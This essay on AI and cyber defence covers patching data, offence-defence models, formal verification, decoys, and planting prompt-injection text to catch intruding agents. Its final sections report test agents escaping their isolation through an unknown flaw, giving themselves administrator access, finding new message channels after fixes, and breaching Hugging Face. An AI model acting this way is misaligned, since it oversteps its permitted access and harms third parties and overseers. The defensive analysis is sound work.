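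Newer data give a more detailed picture. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The security company Qualys tracked how quickly its customers fixed them, counting each flaw on each machine separately, and supplied over a billion records to Verizon. The figures for 2025 come from Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, and, for the seventh day, from CISO Platform:

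| Time | Share still unfixed |
|---|---|
| When CISA lists the flaw | 88% |
| After 7 days, at best | 60–70% |
| After 28 days | 35% |
| Long tail, with no fix in prospect | 9% |

If we use the seven-day figures instead of the 2024 rate and assume steady progress, 69 to 78 per cent of machines are still exposed on day 5, rather than 94 per cent. But steady progress would leave only 13 to 24 per cent unfixed after 28 days, and the actual share was 35 per cent. Organisations seem to fix the easy machines first and then slow down.

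The five-day head start has also disappeared. CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of exploitation, so attacks have already begun at the top of the table, when 88 per cent of the vulnerable machines are exposed. Google's researchers found that in 2018 the first exploitation came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2024 it came an average of one day before the patch, and for 2025 they estimate seven days before, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Before a patch exists, every machine with the flaw is exposed.

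The average can be −7 days even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. For example, they might exploit nine flaws 3 days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. But even for flaws that defenders find first, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) warns that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. If an exploit is ready six hours after the patch, about 98 per cent of machines are still exposed, even at the first week's faster patching rate.

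Defenders haven't become lazier. Qualys's customers closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of flaws to close rose by 78 per cent, to 527 million. Abbasi compares this with 69 million in the first of the four yearly cycles that the data cover. The share still open after 28 days was about 45 per cent then, so organisations have become faster, yet the number of open flaws at that point rose from 31 million to 184 million. (Some of this growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines.)

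Verizon suggests that this may be close to a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast organisations can go while people sort, schedule and approve each change. Abbasi concludes that software must install patches without waiting for people. Qualys sells such software, but the conclusion follows from the figures. Installing updates is a narrow task, so automating it doesn't require a general agent. But it requires permission to change many machines, so a faulty update can do widespread damage, as McAfee's did in 2010. An organisation can reduce the danger by updating a few machines first and continuing only if they still work, though this is slower.

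Most break-ins would still be possible even if every software flaw were patched. In Verizon's data, attackers first got in by exploiting a flaw in 31 per cent of cases. The other 69 per cent, as runZero's *Beyond bugs* points out, began in some other way, such as with a stolen password or a deceived employee.

### Why poorly funded organisations matter so much

A rural hospital may have one person to look after its computers, several machines that can't restart during the day, and equipment whose manufacturer no longer supplies patches. That person has more to do each year. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 16 of CISA's listed vulnerabilities to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have a similar problem. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes reports of possible flaws arriving faster than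 people can check them, and says the backlog has forced programmes that reward such reports, including curl's, to close.

Better AI tools don't automatically make defenders more secure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) records a July 2025 discussion in which about fifty experts thought that organisational problems held back defensive AI more than technical ones did. Organisations have to connect a new tool to old systems, satisfy regulators that its decisions are explainable, and deal with the alerts it produces. Companies also have weak incentives to invest in security, because they pay the whole cost while other people receive much of the benefit. This is especially true of defence against a rogue AI, since a clinic, for example, may hardly notice an intruder that only uses its computers to reach someone else.

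A shortage of skilled attackers used to protect many of these organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart (2017) that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average, and notes that few people could do it. Criminals had to choose their victims, and a small charity was rarely worth the effort. If AI greatly reduces the time and skill required, an attacker can try every organisation, including the small ones.

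A rogue AI has even less reason to be selective. A criminal needs a victim who can pay or has something worth selling, but the AI may only need a place to hide files, relay messages or collect passwords. The clinic's computers couldn't run a large model, but they could do any of these things.

Attackers can also get into a strong organisation through a weak one. Verizon found that 48 per cent of breaches involved a third party, such as a supplier, up from 30 per cent a year earlier. According to CISO Platform, organisations took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive access permissions in suppliers' cloud systems.

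A few weak organisations can account for most of the risk of a break-in. Suppose 990 organisations each have a 0.01 per cent chance of letting an attacker in, and ten each have a 5 per cent chance. The attacker then has a 46 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Halving the risk at all 990 strong organisations reduces this only to 43 per cent, but halving it at the ten weak ones reduces it to 30 per cent. A government that wants to deny a rogue AI any foothold should therefore spend much of its money on organisations that nobody thinks of as important. Even then, a 30 per cent chance of a break-in is too high for a plan that depends on keeping the AI out everywhere.

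### What happens if both sides keep investing?

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to defeat a given amount spent on defence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, though people often treat it as fixed, at three to one for example. A wall along a whole border costs twice as much as a wall along half of it but is far more than twice as useful, because an invader can go round the shorter wall.

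They apply the idea to the search for zero-days. Let N be the number of flaws in the defender's software. A and D are the effort that the attacker and the defender put into looking for them, in units that find one flaw each on average. If each side finds flaws at random, the number of zero-days that the attacker can expect is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero-days available to the attacker is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side puts in five units of effort, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender has missed half of them on average, which leaves 2.5 zero-days. If both sides double their effort, the defender finds all ten flaws and the attacker has no zero-days. At that point, even a hundred times as much effort would gain the attacker nothing.

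When attackers and defenders both put little effort into finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort mostly helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that looking for flaws hardly hampers attackers, because they are unlikely to find the ones that defenders repair. In their model, this holds at low levels of effort. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 50, the attacker can still use an average of 49.75 after the defender's repairs. As the defender's search comes close to covering the whole program, the advantage shifts to the defender.

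The model assumes that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. Real machines remain open until somebody installs the patch. We can add this by supposing that 35 per cent of machines lack the patch for any flaw the defender has found, as in Qualys's data after 28 days:

| Effort by each side | Zero-days (Garfinkel and Dafoe) | Usable flaws on an average machine, with 35% of patches missing |
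|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.5 |

The defenders' long-run advantage almost disappears. If the share of missing patches fell to 9 per cent, the bottom figure in the last column would be 0.9. So finding every flaw helps defenders a great deal only if they also install the patches.

The original model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, while real programmers add them every day, increasingly with AI that speeds up coding. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that the long-run advantage depends on defenders finding most flaws faster than new ones arrive. Designs that rule out whole classes of flaws would help by making N smaller. Another simplification is that each side's discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender and could offset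 the attacker's early gain. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

### Who gains first, and where?

The opposing arguments are hard to weigh against each other because they concern different parts of an attack. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considers how advances in AI would affect them. He then examines another 48 arguments about the nature of cyber conflict and lists 44 effects he expects from AI. CSET reports that these effects don't combine into a single answer. AI will help attackers in some respects, hinder them in others, and leave some things unchanged. CSET's shorter account, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that defenders can take several actions to improve their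 odds.

The patching figures are the best reason to expect attackers to gain in the short term. An attacker can use a better model on the day it comes out, while a defender has to test it, buy it, connect it to existing systems and install the fixes it suggests. In the longer term, defenders have advantages that attackers can't easily copy. They can search their own source code before releasing it, they may lawfully use any model on the market, and each flaw they remove stays removed on every machine that installs the update. Attackers may respond by deceiving people more and exploiting software less, as several experts at the 2025 discussion expected.

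The change probably won't come everywhere at once. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI makes the least difference when state-sponsored attackers target large, well-funded organisations, partly because a large network gives the defender's AI more data to learn from. The essay's evidence stops in early 2025, before the most capable AI attackers, so the size of these organisations' advantage is uncertain. But Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also suggests that a well-funded organisation with relatively little software to protect could find nearly all of its flaws long before the same happens across the internet as a whole.

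Relatively few companies own enough advanced chips to run a rogue AI at full strength, and they are among the richest in the world. The AI may therefore find it easy to break into the computers of a clinic or small business, but much harder to take over a data centre by exploiting flaws in its software. It would have more reason to try stealing access keys from one of the data centre's customers.

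## Can systems be built so that a cleverer attacker gains nothing?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, extra effort gains an attacker nothing once the defender has found every flaw. Defenders can sometimes get the same result by building a system in which a whole kind of attack is impossible. Greater intelligence then doesn't help the attacker with that kind of attack, though it may still help them find another.

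### Taking away the route

Four common measures each close some routes and leave others open:

| Measure | What an intruder can no longer do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Take over a program by overwriting its memory | Exploit a mistake in the program's logic, such as a missing password check |
| Network segmentation | Connect freely from one part of a network to another | Use the connections that the firewall allows |
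| One-way data link | Send anything back along the link | Arrive by another route, such as an engineer's USB stick |
| Least privilege | Make a hijacked program do things it never had permission to do | Misuse the permissions it does have |

A program written in C may let an overlong name overwrite the return address, as in the Cyber Grand Challenge example. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the program stops when it tries to write outside the 20 bytes set aside for the name. The attacker can still crash it, but can't take it over this way.

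A one-way data link can be an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. If a power station sends its readings to head office over such a fibre, an intruder at head office can't send a command back over it, because nothing at that end emits light. Other routes into the station may remain. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, point out that many supposedly isolated systems are connected from time to time for software updates, often through USB sticks.

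Physics enforces the one-way link, but the other three measures rely on software, such as a compiler, a firewall or an operating system, and that software can have flaws. Formal verification can rule out such flaws.

### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification. For the program that stores a name, the specification could have two conditions, which must hold for every possible name:

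1. The program changes nothing after byte 20.
2. The first 20 letters of the name, or all of them if there are fewer, end up in the 20 bytes in the right order.

Suppose the program copies one letter at a time and stops at the end of the name or after the twentieth letter, whichever comes first. A name of 20 letters or fewer ends by byte 20, and copying a longer name stops there, so no name can alter the return address in bytes 21 to 24. A fuzzer couldn't establish this by trying names, since there are about 3 × 10⁴² names of exactly 30 letters. The proof covers every name an attacker could choose, however intelligent the attacker is.

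The second condition is necessary because a program that does nothing would satisfy the first. Neither condition covers whether the person typing is authorized to use the program. The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the best-known verified operating-system kernel, warns that proofs establish exactly what people stated, which may not be what they meant.

### A kernel with a proof

That kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows its specification. They believed this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. Later proofs showed that no program can change data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality) without permission.

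If a rogue AI takes over one program on a computer running seL4, it can send the kernel any requests in any order. seL4's proof covers every such sequence, so choosing requests cleverly won't give the AI access to another program's memory.

This holds only if the assumptions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* are true. The hardware must work correctly, and so must about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices that can write directly to memory must not misbehave. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, through which one program can work out another's secrets from how long operations take. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work to extend the proofs to timing channels. Until that work is finished, a cleverer attacker could gain something from timing.

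### What the Red Team couldn't do

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used seL4 and other verified software to protect vehicles, including a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter. A "Red Team" of professional attackers had all the source code and design documents but wasn't allowed to touch the vehicles or attack the hardware.

The Red Team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer, and then took control of the quadcopter.

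Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a memory-safe language. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The Red Team had another six weeks to break in and failed.

The second round more closely resembled containing an AI that already has a foothold. The engineers added a computer on which seL4 separated two partitions, one holding the critical software and the other holding ordinary, unverified Linux with a camera program. The Red Team began with full administrator control of the Linux partition. According to Fisher and colleagues, after six weeks the Red Team had neither broken out of the partition nor disrupted the vehicles' operation. During one flight the team destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

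Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the Red Team's final report, is less positive. It credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but records that vulnerabilities remained at the end. The Red Team got an aircraft past a geofence, a software limit on where it could fly, because the specification didn't match what the designers wanted. They made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Radio communications also had weaknesses, many of which DARPA had decided early on not to address. People who weren't experts in the verification tools sometimes thought they had guarantees they didn't.

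All the reported failures lay outside what the engineers had proved. This is a good sign for the proofs but less reassuring about whole vehicles, since a cleverer attacker would presumably be better at finding a badly written specification. That human experts failed for six weeks is also weak evidence about how a far more capable attacker would do. The proof that seL4 separates its partitions is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on who is attacking.

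### Can AI make proofs cheap?

Fisher and colleagues report that seL4's 10,000 or so lines of C took two person-years to design and write, and that the proof took another 11. The team spent nine more improving its tools. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, a proof for the 54 million lines of code in the AI Cyber Challenge final would take about 59,000 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in these methods, so all of them together would need about 12 years. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) adds that updating the software means rewriting the proofs.

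Language models have improved quickly at this work. GPT-4 proved only 20 per cent of one set of seL4 theorems, although nearly 40 per cent of them needed just a one-line proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented in 2026, reports that a language model combined with conventional proof tools proved up to 77.6 per cent of another set, which may differ in difficulty. In both tests, people had already done a large part of the job by working out which theorems to prove.

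*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a more impressive result, the use of AI agents to verify a whole kernel. The kernel was xv6, a small Unix-like system used in teaching, and the project took 102 days, including building the proof framework. The kernel has 6,657 lines and the proof about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with 48 for seL4. Nobody has to read the proof, because a conventional program checks it. The researchers still had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

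Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code, since it is easier to write a program and its proof together. The xv6 code was not written with verification in mind, but apart from fixing 11 bugs, the agents needed to make only minor changes to it. The proof also covers the start-up code and low-level instructions that the seL4 proofs assume to be correct.

The proof covers less in other respects. Its example theorem is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the computer prints those words, reports one of a few permitted errors, or prints nothing, so a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it. The proof also doesn't show that one program can't read another's secrets, which matters a great deal if a rogue AI is looking for passwords. And the project found a bug in the official mathematical description of the processor, which proofs normally depend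 on being correct.

Translating old programs into a memory-safe language is less ambitious than proving them correct, but could cover far more software. DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to translate C into Rust automatically. "The Great Refactor", a proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would do this for widely used open-source code. It is difficult to make a program memory-safe without otherwise changing it. Success rates based only on automatic tests could be too high, as they were for AI-written patches.

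### Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee safety against AI that is cleverer than people, because no intelligence can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They also think a hostile AI will very likely find a way in wherever no proof of safety exists.

Their plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AI could write a program along with a proof that the program meets a specification written by people. A small, reliable checker would then verify the proof before the program runs. They want to build such checks into hardware, so that an AI chip would not run unproven code and a DNA synthesiser would not fill an order without a proof of safety. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that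 run AI and the factories that make them.

This is a good answer to the worry that a defence using general AI inherits the AI's defects. The defence relies only on the checker, which is about as narrow as software gets, so the model can be however general, and even hostile. But people must understand the specification themselves, because an AI allowed to write it could leave out a condition that matters.

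Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a rogue AI with a stolen key has valid credentials. To keep it out, the specification would have to require that the key's rightful owner is the one using it, which a computer cannot directly observe.

### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain internal faults in the code, but they had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software, and notes that perfect software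 would leave the other 80 per cent.

He thinks the gap is much wider for the threats that worry people most. Proving that a strand of DNA is harmless would require an accurate model of its effects on the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Proving that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone would require a model of its readers' minds. A verified login system also gives no protection if an AI persuades an employee to let it in.

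One commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than some of his opponents make. Proving that a synthesiser can't produce certain pathogens requires a comparison with a list of them, not a simulation of the body. This is a fair point, though such a synthesiser protects only against the pathogens on the list.

Another reply in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proving a program is safe from others is feasible, because the proof needs to describe only that program and what it should do. Proving that the program is no threat to others is harder, because the proof would have to cover every system the program might reach. For example, the program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown flaw in a database somewhere on the internet.

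Omohundro replied that he focuses on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, which is the feasible side of this distinction. He also accepts that older systems will remain vulnerable during a dangerous transition, and that a rogue AI hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem. Dickson is probably right that nobody will soon prove an AI harmless, but defenders can often verify the kernel it runs on without proving anything about the AI.

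### Does computability theory rule this out?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that even this kind of hope runs into a mathematical limit. (The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published their article in 2021.) They prove that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running it will harm people. The proof goes as follows:

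1. Suppose there is a checker that always answers this question correctly.
2. Take any program T that can't affect the outside world, and any input for it. Write a new program that runs T on that input and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes, so the checker's answer reveals whether T finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every T and every input. The checker therefore can't exist.

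For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and the new program could delete a hospital's files if T finds one. To judge this program correctly, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

A conservative checker avoids the difficulty by accepting a program only if it comes with a proof of safety. It would reject the program above without having to work out whether such a number exists. The theorem rules out a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction, but it allows one that never accepts a harmful program and sometimes rejects a harmless one.

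Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the impossibility to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Whether a kernel always follows its specification is such a question, yet Klein and colleagues answered it for seL4. They needed an answer for only one kernel, which they had designed with the proof in mind. Omohundro makes the same point to people who bring up Turing's result.

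Alfonseca and colleagues also use tiny programs as an example. In 2016, nobody knew whether about 40 of the simple machines with five internal states would ever stop. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. No general method exists for machines of every size, but people can still settle particular cases.

The 2016 article considers verifying restricted kinds of program, but dismisses this as useless against a superintelligence, which would run general programs and respond to the state of the whole world. This is a strong objection to proving a superintelligence harmless, but a much weaker one to verifying the system it is attacking.

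### What a cautious checker refuses

A checker that refuses every program is safe but useless, so a checker's value depends on how many safe programs it accepts. Suppose a program is safe, but proving it requires ten theorems, and an automatic prover has a 77.6 per cent chance of proving each one, independently of the rest. The chance of proving all ten is 0.776¹⁰, or about 8 per cent, so the checker would refuse about 92 per cent of such programs. Programmers could reduce the refusals by simplifying a program or writing the missing proofs themselves, but both take time.

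Weaker guarantees are easier to provide. Fisher and colleagues describe Infer, a tool that Facebook's programmers had to satisfy before adding new code. It checked a change in under ten minutes but covered only a couple of common kinds of mistake. Full proofs of correctness guarantee much more, but many of the verified systems that Fisher and colleagues list are slower than ordinary ones or lack some of their features.

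A strict checker is practical on a flight computer, which runs the same few programs for years. It is harder to use at a cloud company, which sells customers the ability to run almost anything. Poorly funded organisations, which are already slow to install patches, would struggle to replace old software that the checker rejected. If owners respond by allowing exceptions, a rogue AI will try to get itself exempted.

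The drawback would be greatest for the chips that run AI. Tegmark and Omohundro think language models are too messy to verify easily, and expect that powerful proven programs won't be neural networks. A chip that required a proof of harmlessness would therefore block every useful language model as well as any rogue one. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, favours building verified tools but calls them uncompetitive as a replacement for general AI. A chip could instead require only a proof that a program will stay inside its own partition. Ordinary language models could then run, but so could a rogue one, with whatever network access and passwords its partition allowed.

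## Can specialised tools detect and stop a general agent during an attack?

Formal verification can keep an intruder inside its partition, but an intruder with a stolen password can do a lot of harm there without breaking any rule. Defenders then have to detect the intruder and cut it off. Security tools detect intruders by recognising traces of earlier attacks, spotting unusual behaviour, or monitoring decoys that legitimate users have no reason to touch.

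### Signatures, behaviour and decoys

A signature is a trace of an earlier attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or an internet address the attacker used. A signature-based tool compares each new file and connection with a list of signatures. This is fast and causes few false alarms, but it works only if the intruder leaves a trace that somebody has already seen.

Human criminals often reuse their tools for months, which gives defenders time to circulate a list of them. An AI agent can write a new program for each victim and change its addresses during the attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's findings by the Italian company noze, reports that the agents communicated through public websites and used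 more than a hundred single-use addresses at one of them. A blocklist would have included each address only after the agents had finished with it. Blocking the websites altogether is awkward because honest people use them too.

Behavioural detection looks at what an intruder does. Some tools learn what is normal on a network and flag departures from it. Others look for particular outcomes. Elastic, a company that sells detection software, recommends the second approach for AI agents and lists four outcomes to watch for:

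- a program that processes uploaded files opens a command line or downloads something
- a program collects passwords or keys
- somebody uses those keys from an unfamiliar place or in an unusual way
- a recently created program contacts an unusual destination.

An agent can reach each outcome by thousands of commands, but it can hardly spread without reaching some of these outcomes. Ashby's water bath had the same advantage, because a few kinds of event made up an enormous number of sequences. Elastic doesn't claim that its rules would catch an agent built to evade them.

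Behavioural tools raise more false alarms than signature-based tools do. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day and a rule wrongly flags one in 100,000. The rule will raise 100 false alarms a day, and if a real intrusion triggers five alerts, someone has to find them among 105. Many companies now use a language model for the first round of sorting.

AI agents also leave some distinctive traces. According to Elastic, the agents at Hugging Face repeated commands that had already worked, followed skilful moves with malformed ones, and left encryption keys behind. These habits helped investigators recognise an AI, but better models will probably have fewer of them.

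A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake database, password or computer, that defenders set up to attract, reveal and study intruders. No employee has a reason to use it, so almost any contact is suspicious, however the intruder got there. Decoys therefore depend less on predicting the attacker's methods than the other two approaches do. They fail if the intruder never touches one, or touches one only after taking what it wanted.

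### Do decoys work against AI attackers?

Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025), in *Perry*, built copies of small networks and ran different attackers against different arrangements of decoys. One attacker was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose its own commands and read the results. It had ten attempts at stealing data under each condition:

| Defence | Successful thefts | Commands spent on decoys |
|---|---|---|
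| No decoys | 2 of 10 | 0% |
| Static decoys | 0 of 10 | 92% |
| Layered decoys (fake machines, passwords and data) | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Decoys that raise an alarm when touched | 0 of 10 | 88% |

The thefts are too few to prove much. Only two of the 40 attempts succeeded, both among the ten without decoys. If decoys made no difference, both successes would fall in that group about 6 per cent of the time. The share of wasted commands is more convincing, since it was close to 90 per cent in all three conditions with decoys. But this older model usually failed even without decoys. A more capable agent might waste fewer commands, or succeed with the ones it didn't waste.

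Scripted attackers, which follow a fixed strategy, coped better with decoys. They were quick enough to try every path, so passive decoys usually only delayed them. To stop them, the defence had to react, for example by resetting any machine that had touched a decoy.

The researchers modelled one network on the American credit agency Equifax, where thieves stole about 143 million people's records in 2017. Without decoys, one scripted attacker achieved all its goals. Layered decoys reduced this to 86 per cent, and adding detailed monitoring of every machine reduced it to 3 per cent. On a network modelled on the Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline that criminals attacked in 2021, the same attacker still achieved 60 per cent of its goals against the strongest of these defences. Decoys seem to be better at detecting attackers than at obstructing them, and how well they work depends heavily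 on the network.

The delays also depend on how much the attacker knows. In the Equifax copy, layered decoys delayed an attacker that was new to the network by 49 per cent, but delayed one that already knew its layout by only about 2.5 per cent. Defenders can partly make up for this by leaking a false map, which slowed the informed attacker by 54.5 per cent in the pipeline copy.

Singer and colleagues accept that their experiments can't test defences against attackers nobody has foreseen. One such attacker, an agent that watches for traps, is already appearing. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes agents that skip machines they suspect of being honeypots. *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for testing honeypots run by language models, lets its hacking agents report a suspected trap and leave. Defenders are trying to make the traps more convincing. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), for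 instance, proposes luring attackers into an isolated copy. A suspicious agent still helps the defender a little, because it will probably also avoid a few real machines that look odd.

### Text written for the intruder

Defenders can use prompt injection against an intruding agent by planting instructions where it will read them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) used this technique to look for AI attackers on the public internet. The honeypot was a deliberately vulnerable server containing text that only a language model would be likely to obey. It also measured how quickly attackers responded, since a person takes longer than a model to read a message and type an answer.

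In about three months the server recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which 8 may have come from AI agents. When only about one attempt in a million comes from an agent, a single test isn't enough. A test that wrongly flagged one attempt in 10,000 would have produced about 813 false alarms alongside the 8 possible agents. The share of agents has probably grown a lot since 2024.

Other researchers have tried to do more than identify the intruder. *Say Shibboleth* describes planted text that disrupts an agent's work, and traps that lead an agent to compromise the computer it is running from. These methods have serious limits as a way of stopping a rogue AI:

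- The agent has to obey. Developers are trying to make models ignore instructions hidden in what they read, because honest users need protection from prompt injection. Every improvement makes the defender's trick weaker.
- The defender's own AI tools may read the same text, and it could mislead them too.
- Striking back can hurt a bystander. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from a computer rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, so a trap that damaged "the attacker's machine" would have damaged that customer's.

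Planted text is therefore more useful for detecting an agent than for controlling it. An agent that reads the text and continues has still accessed a honeypot, so the defender loses little when the text fails to control it.

### Cutting an intruder off

After detecting an intruder, defenders can cut off some of the resources it needs to keep running:

| What defenders cut off | Who can do it | What the intruder may have left |
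|---|---|---|
| Accounts and keys | The organisation that issued them | Keys nobody knows it stole, or a way to make new ones |
| Network routes | The owner of the network | Another route, such as a website that staff need |
| Computing power | The owner of the machines | Copies running somewhere else |

It is hard to decide when to cut off an intruder. Suppose an intruder holds ten stolen passwords and the responders know about one. If they cancel it, the intruder learns that somebody has noticed and switches to the other nine. Responders therefore often prefer to find all of the intruder's access first and cut it off at once, but the intruder keeps working while they look, and a faster intruder can do more damage in that time. A reasonable compromise is to let software block the intruder's network route immediately, which gives people time to trace the accounts.

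The victim of an attack can cancel its own passwords and close its own connections, but it usually can't switch off the attacking model. If the model is running in somebody else's data centre, only the owner of that data centre can do that.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working exploits. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They used that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face by uploading data that its software handled unsafely.

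*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and a Redwood Research researcher, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on an unreleased research model, while Redwood Research estimates that the released model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity.

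The following times come from Hugging Face's findings, as noze reports them, and from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026:

| Time in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9th, 02:28 | Earliest attacker action that Hugging Face could reconstruct |
| Saturday 11th | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| Saturday 11th, 22:43 | A stolen key gives them administrator powers over several groups of machines |
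| Monday 13th, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cuts network access |
| Thursday 16th | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| Sunday 19th | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents inside its own systems |
| Monday 20th | OpenAI connects the two incidents and starts shutting the agents down |
| Saturday 25th | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

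Neither Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) nor noze's summary gives a time for the first alert or the first human response, so the delay between them is unknown. But the table does provide one of the measurements that the argument about slow humans needs. According to OpenAI, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having wide administrative access. They were then active for another 39 hours or so. (OpenAI describes their powers on Saturday night as slightly narrower than noze does.)

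Thirteen hours is fast for an attack of this size, but it still leaves time for people to respond. A duty officer who took thirty minutes to approve a disconnection could have acted on Saturday afternoon if someone had called them. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend affected the response.

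### What the detectors caught

Hugging Face says AI discovered the attack. Its anomaly detector uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise, and the company says a combination of signals revealed the intrusion.

Later findings are less favourable. According to noze, several layers of the security system produced signals, but their priority stayed too low and nothing combined them while the attack was under way. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the company's defences blocked repeated attempts over several days and nobody reacted. All three accounts can be true if the detectors worked early and the language model connected their signals late. In that case, the individual detectors were good enough, and the weakness was in turning alerts into decisions.

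OpenAI had the same problem. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to agents taking the ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the internal software service, responders found that an agent had given itself administrator access. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

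Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, after OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, with the same persistent agents and the same complicated service. The next day the agents found a new way to leave one another messages, and soon afterwards they used a different flaw to reach the internet. This is a clear real example of an agent getting past a fixed list of responses.

OpenAI's coding product also has a second model that can review risky actions before they take effect. It wasn't in use during the incident, but it might have helped. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This is encouraging for single-purpose guardrails, although the test was preliminary and OpenAI already knew what the reviewer should find.

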